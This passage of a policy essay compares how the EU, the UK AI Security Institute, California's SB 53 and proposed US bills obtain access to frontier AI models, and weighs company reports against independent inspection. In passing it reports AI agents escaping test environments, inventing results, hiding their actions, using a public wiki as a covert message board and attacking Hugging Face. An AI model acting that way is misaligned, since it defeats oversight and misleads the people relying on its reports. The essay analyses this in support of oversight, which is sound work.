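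In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that another committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models. Access has improved since then. In a House of Lords exchange in June 2026, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government confirmed that the institute had tested Mythos and Fable before launch. The peer who raised the matter said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Anthropic may have fixed some of these weaknesses before the release. If it did not, the institute had the access it needed but no power to act on what it found.

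A statute would solve only part of the problem, because US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would give the UK little power over a model that a Californian company uses only internally. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduces part of a letter from the institute that the prime minister read to MPs on November 30. In it, the institute warned that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Much of that work happens outside the UK's jurisdiction.

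California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Developers write their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish them with redactions and must follow them. Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for a plan. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state has no right to query a model, so it would probably need a whistleblower or a later incident to discover that a statement was false.

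The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan US House bill with independent audits, incident reports and duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version by Representative Lori Trahan with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

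| Authority or proposal | Access to models | Power to stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can demand it, under the conditions of Article 92 | Can restrict, withdraw or recall | In force |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to | None | No statute |
| California, SB 53 | None | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal evaluations | Could block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Proposed |
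| MONITOR Act | Federal evaluations | Advanced models would need approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would provide the most access, because evaluators stationed inside a company could examine a model before anyone outside uses it. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and developers might replace their models several times in that period.

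### The case for relying on reports

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email may read like any other work email asking the recipient to open an attachment before a deadline, with only the attachment being malicious. A test can show that a model writes persuasive emails, but legitimate users need that ability too. Regulators might therefore learn more from email providers and victims than from testing the model.

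UK ministers have taken a similar view. When asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kanishka Narayan gave much the same answer in April 2026 to a question about compulsory safety assessments for models with dangerous offensive capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

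Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about fraud, or about a hospital tool that misjudges symptoms. But some hazards arise before a product has any users. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases over the summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One of the summer's incidents, the attack on Hugging Face, began in a test inside OpenAI, where there was no point of use to regulate. Context also matters less if a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, because very few harmless purposes require complete instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted outsiders to keep testing models, and thought the tests should give early warning of what attackers could soon do.

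Another argument for reports is that tests go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve others, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves society exposed. A law that required a particular test could go out of date as quickly as the institute's Zero Energy range did. Lawmakers can avoid this by legislating a right of access and leaving the choice of test to the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators need continued access to old versions of a model, so that others can repeat a test after the developer has moved to a newer one.

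Developers also worry about leaks. Even log-probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. Suppose a model computes 8,000 internal numbers at its last step and uses fixed weights to turn them into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. The scores can vary in only about 8,000 independent ways, no matter how many sets of them a tester collects. The tester can count these ways to learn the model's internal width, which developers often keep secret. Testers who can examine the safety classifiers may learn how to defeat them, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

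Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and list ways to prevent them. A developer can let testers run some white-box tools through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. It can give them temporary accounts with minimal permissions, record everything they do, and keep sensitive documents in a room on its premises. More advanced tools, such as secure enclaves (protected hardware that keeps the model and the tester's data private), are not yet efficient enough for large computations.

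These measures protect the developer's secrets better than they protect everyone else from the model. According to Narayan's statement, the AI Security Institute itself reported one or more of the summer's incidents. A government that tests agents that lack safeguards therefore needs containment as good as it would demand from a developer.

A regulator may also lack the staff to use its powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. If the 36 people worked 44 weeks a year and spent a third of their time on assessments of that size, they could complete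 about 19 a year. That would be enough to assess each of the five largest developers nearly four times a year, but not enough to assess all of the 30 or more providers that received requests for information.

Concentrating on a few developers therefore makes sense, and it also answers much of the complaint that model-level rules are a burden. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that the bill focuses on only a handful of companies. Charnock and colleagues' graded access would reduce the burden further, because a minor update would not need the full examination. But a rule based only on size would miss small developers, which can sometimes obtain dangerous abilities cheaply, for instance by distilling a larger model.

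Some critics object to the power itself. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Londono prefers voluntary arrangements. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he welcomes an agreement between the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. His worry about sanctions is reasonable, but it applies more to the power to stop a model than to the power to examine one. A legislature can grant the power to examine models while setting narrow grounds for stopping them. In Europe, a structured dialogue normally comes before an order under Article 93, and the developer can use it to offer its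 own commitments.

### The case for access

Charnock and colleagues argue mainly that deeper access reduces false negatives, cases in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability. The experiments described earlier support this for access to fine-tuning and training data.

Access has a further advantage for models that developers use internally. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Employees may also have versions without safeguards, and the models they use may be able to reach training systems and security controls. If the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires come every 13 weeks and a model is internal-only for six weeks, there is a 6/13 (about 46%) chance that a summary falls due in that time, so the state would more often than not hear about the model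 at the same time as the public.

Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally. It would cover what the model can do, whether it tends to misbehave, and which systems and permissions it has. Developers would share details about insider threats only with regulators, since publishing them could help a malicious employee. These reports would be far more useful than usage statistics because they draw on company information, but the developer would still run the tests, choose the evidence and write the conclusions.

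A bill introduced in the House in June has the same weakness. It would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Unlike most incident rules, this could warn the government before anyone is harmed. However, a developer can report only the capabilities it has found, so one that tested less would have less to report.

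Regulators that rely on companies' accounts also depend on when companies choose to report. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, as a message board. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The Commission acknowledged receiving an incident report but would not say when it arrived, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

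Outsiders with access have sometimes found problems before any victim did. In May 2026, METR published a study of agents used inside AI companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments, inventing results and trying to hide what they had done. The study came out about two months before the attack on Hugging Face and did not prevent it, but it had documented the kind of behaviour involved.

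### What access costs

METR estimates that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. The developer has to provide staff to supervise visitors, prepare secure systems and answer questions, often the same people who would otherwise be fixing the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single liaison, which would save time on negotiation but not on the tests. A long examination can also delay a release, even of a harmless model.

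Inspectors who spend months inside a company may come to see things its way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Banking is a mixed precedent. In a 2009 review of the New York Fed's bank supervision, Columbia professor David Beim found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. AI has the added difficulty that few people have the necessary skills. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and his co-author Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI. Regulators will probably recruit from the companies they inspect and lose staff to them, though these moves do not mean that the report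 is biased. Rotating examiners between companies would help, but it would also mean more shared know-how and so a greater risk of leaks.

For now, a right to inspect weights may add less than lawmakers expect. In several of the auditing games, skillful prompting worked better than tools that read a model's activations. The most valuable legal rights today are probably the rights to query a model without its safeguards, to fine-tune it and to search its training data. Interpretability may improve, so a law would be better if it allowed whatever access a test requires instead of listing the methods used in 2026.

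Giving investigators raw usage logs creates a privacy problem. The logs contain the most evidence about misuse, but also what millions of people have asked about their health, work and politics. A government with a copy could use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety. It would be safer for inspectors to work on the company's systems, read only conversations linked to a flagged account or a known incident, and take away their findings but not the text of the conversations. METR has asked for something similar with training data, which it wants to search using AI classifiers. Inspectors working on a company's systems would have to trust that its search covers all the records, though they could test this by searching for conversations they had planted.

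### Reports that lead to inspections

A regulator can use both reports and access. Under Article 92, the Commission can move from an information request to an evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels matter because a developer could otherwise prevent an inspection by not sending the report that would trigger it.

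In the Carnegie report's "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 has put much more of the trust into practice than the verification. The report says California will need better incident information, stronger evaluations, and a response to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

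In its public risk report, Anthropic gave its estimate of its own acceleration only as below a factor of two. Under a trust-but-verify law, a claim so close to an important threshold could entitle the state to see the underlying data and interview the researchers. METR did roughly this by agreement, but a state with this legal power would not need the company's consent.

Under METR's proposal, companies would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents clearly violated the intentions of developers or users, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. A quick first inquiry could establish basic facts for the public. A longer one would examine the questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI left out, such as how the behaviour arose in training, and check whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. Without that check, a company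 could block the specific method an agent used without correcting the tendency that led the agent to look for it.

Even under this scheme, an inspection triggered by a report could not begin until the report was made. OpenAI's staff did not regard the message board they saw in May as serious, so it might not have led to an investigation.

Adding other triggers can make up for this. Suppose, using invented figures, that reports lead a regulator to 30% of the models that need inspection. If it also inspected a fifth of all other models at random, it would reach 44% of them. If it instead inspected every model above some threshold of capability or computing power, and 90% of the models needing inspection that reports missed were above it, it would reach 93%. A threshold can also trigger an inspection before anyone is harmed. Random checks are still useful for models just below the threshold,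 and they make it riskier for a developer to leave something out of a report.

Any such design also needs rules for preserving evidence. METR could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it, and companies may delete ordinary logs before a full inquiry begins. The rules could require the developer to preserve the model, its transcripts and the relevant training records as soon as a serious incident is reported, until the regulator has decided whether to inspect them.
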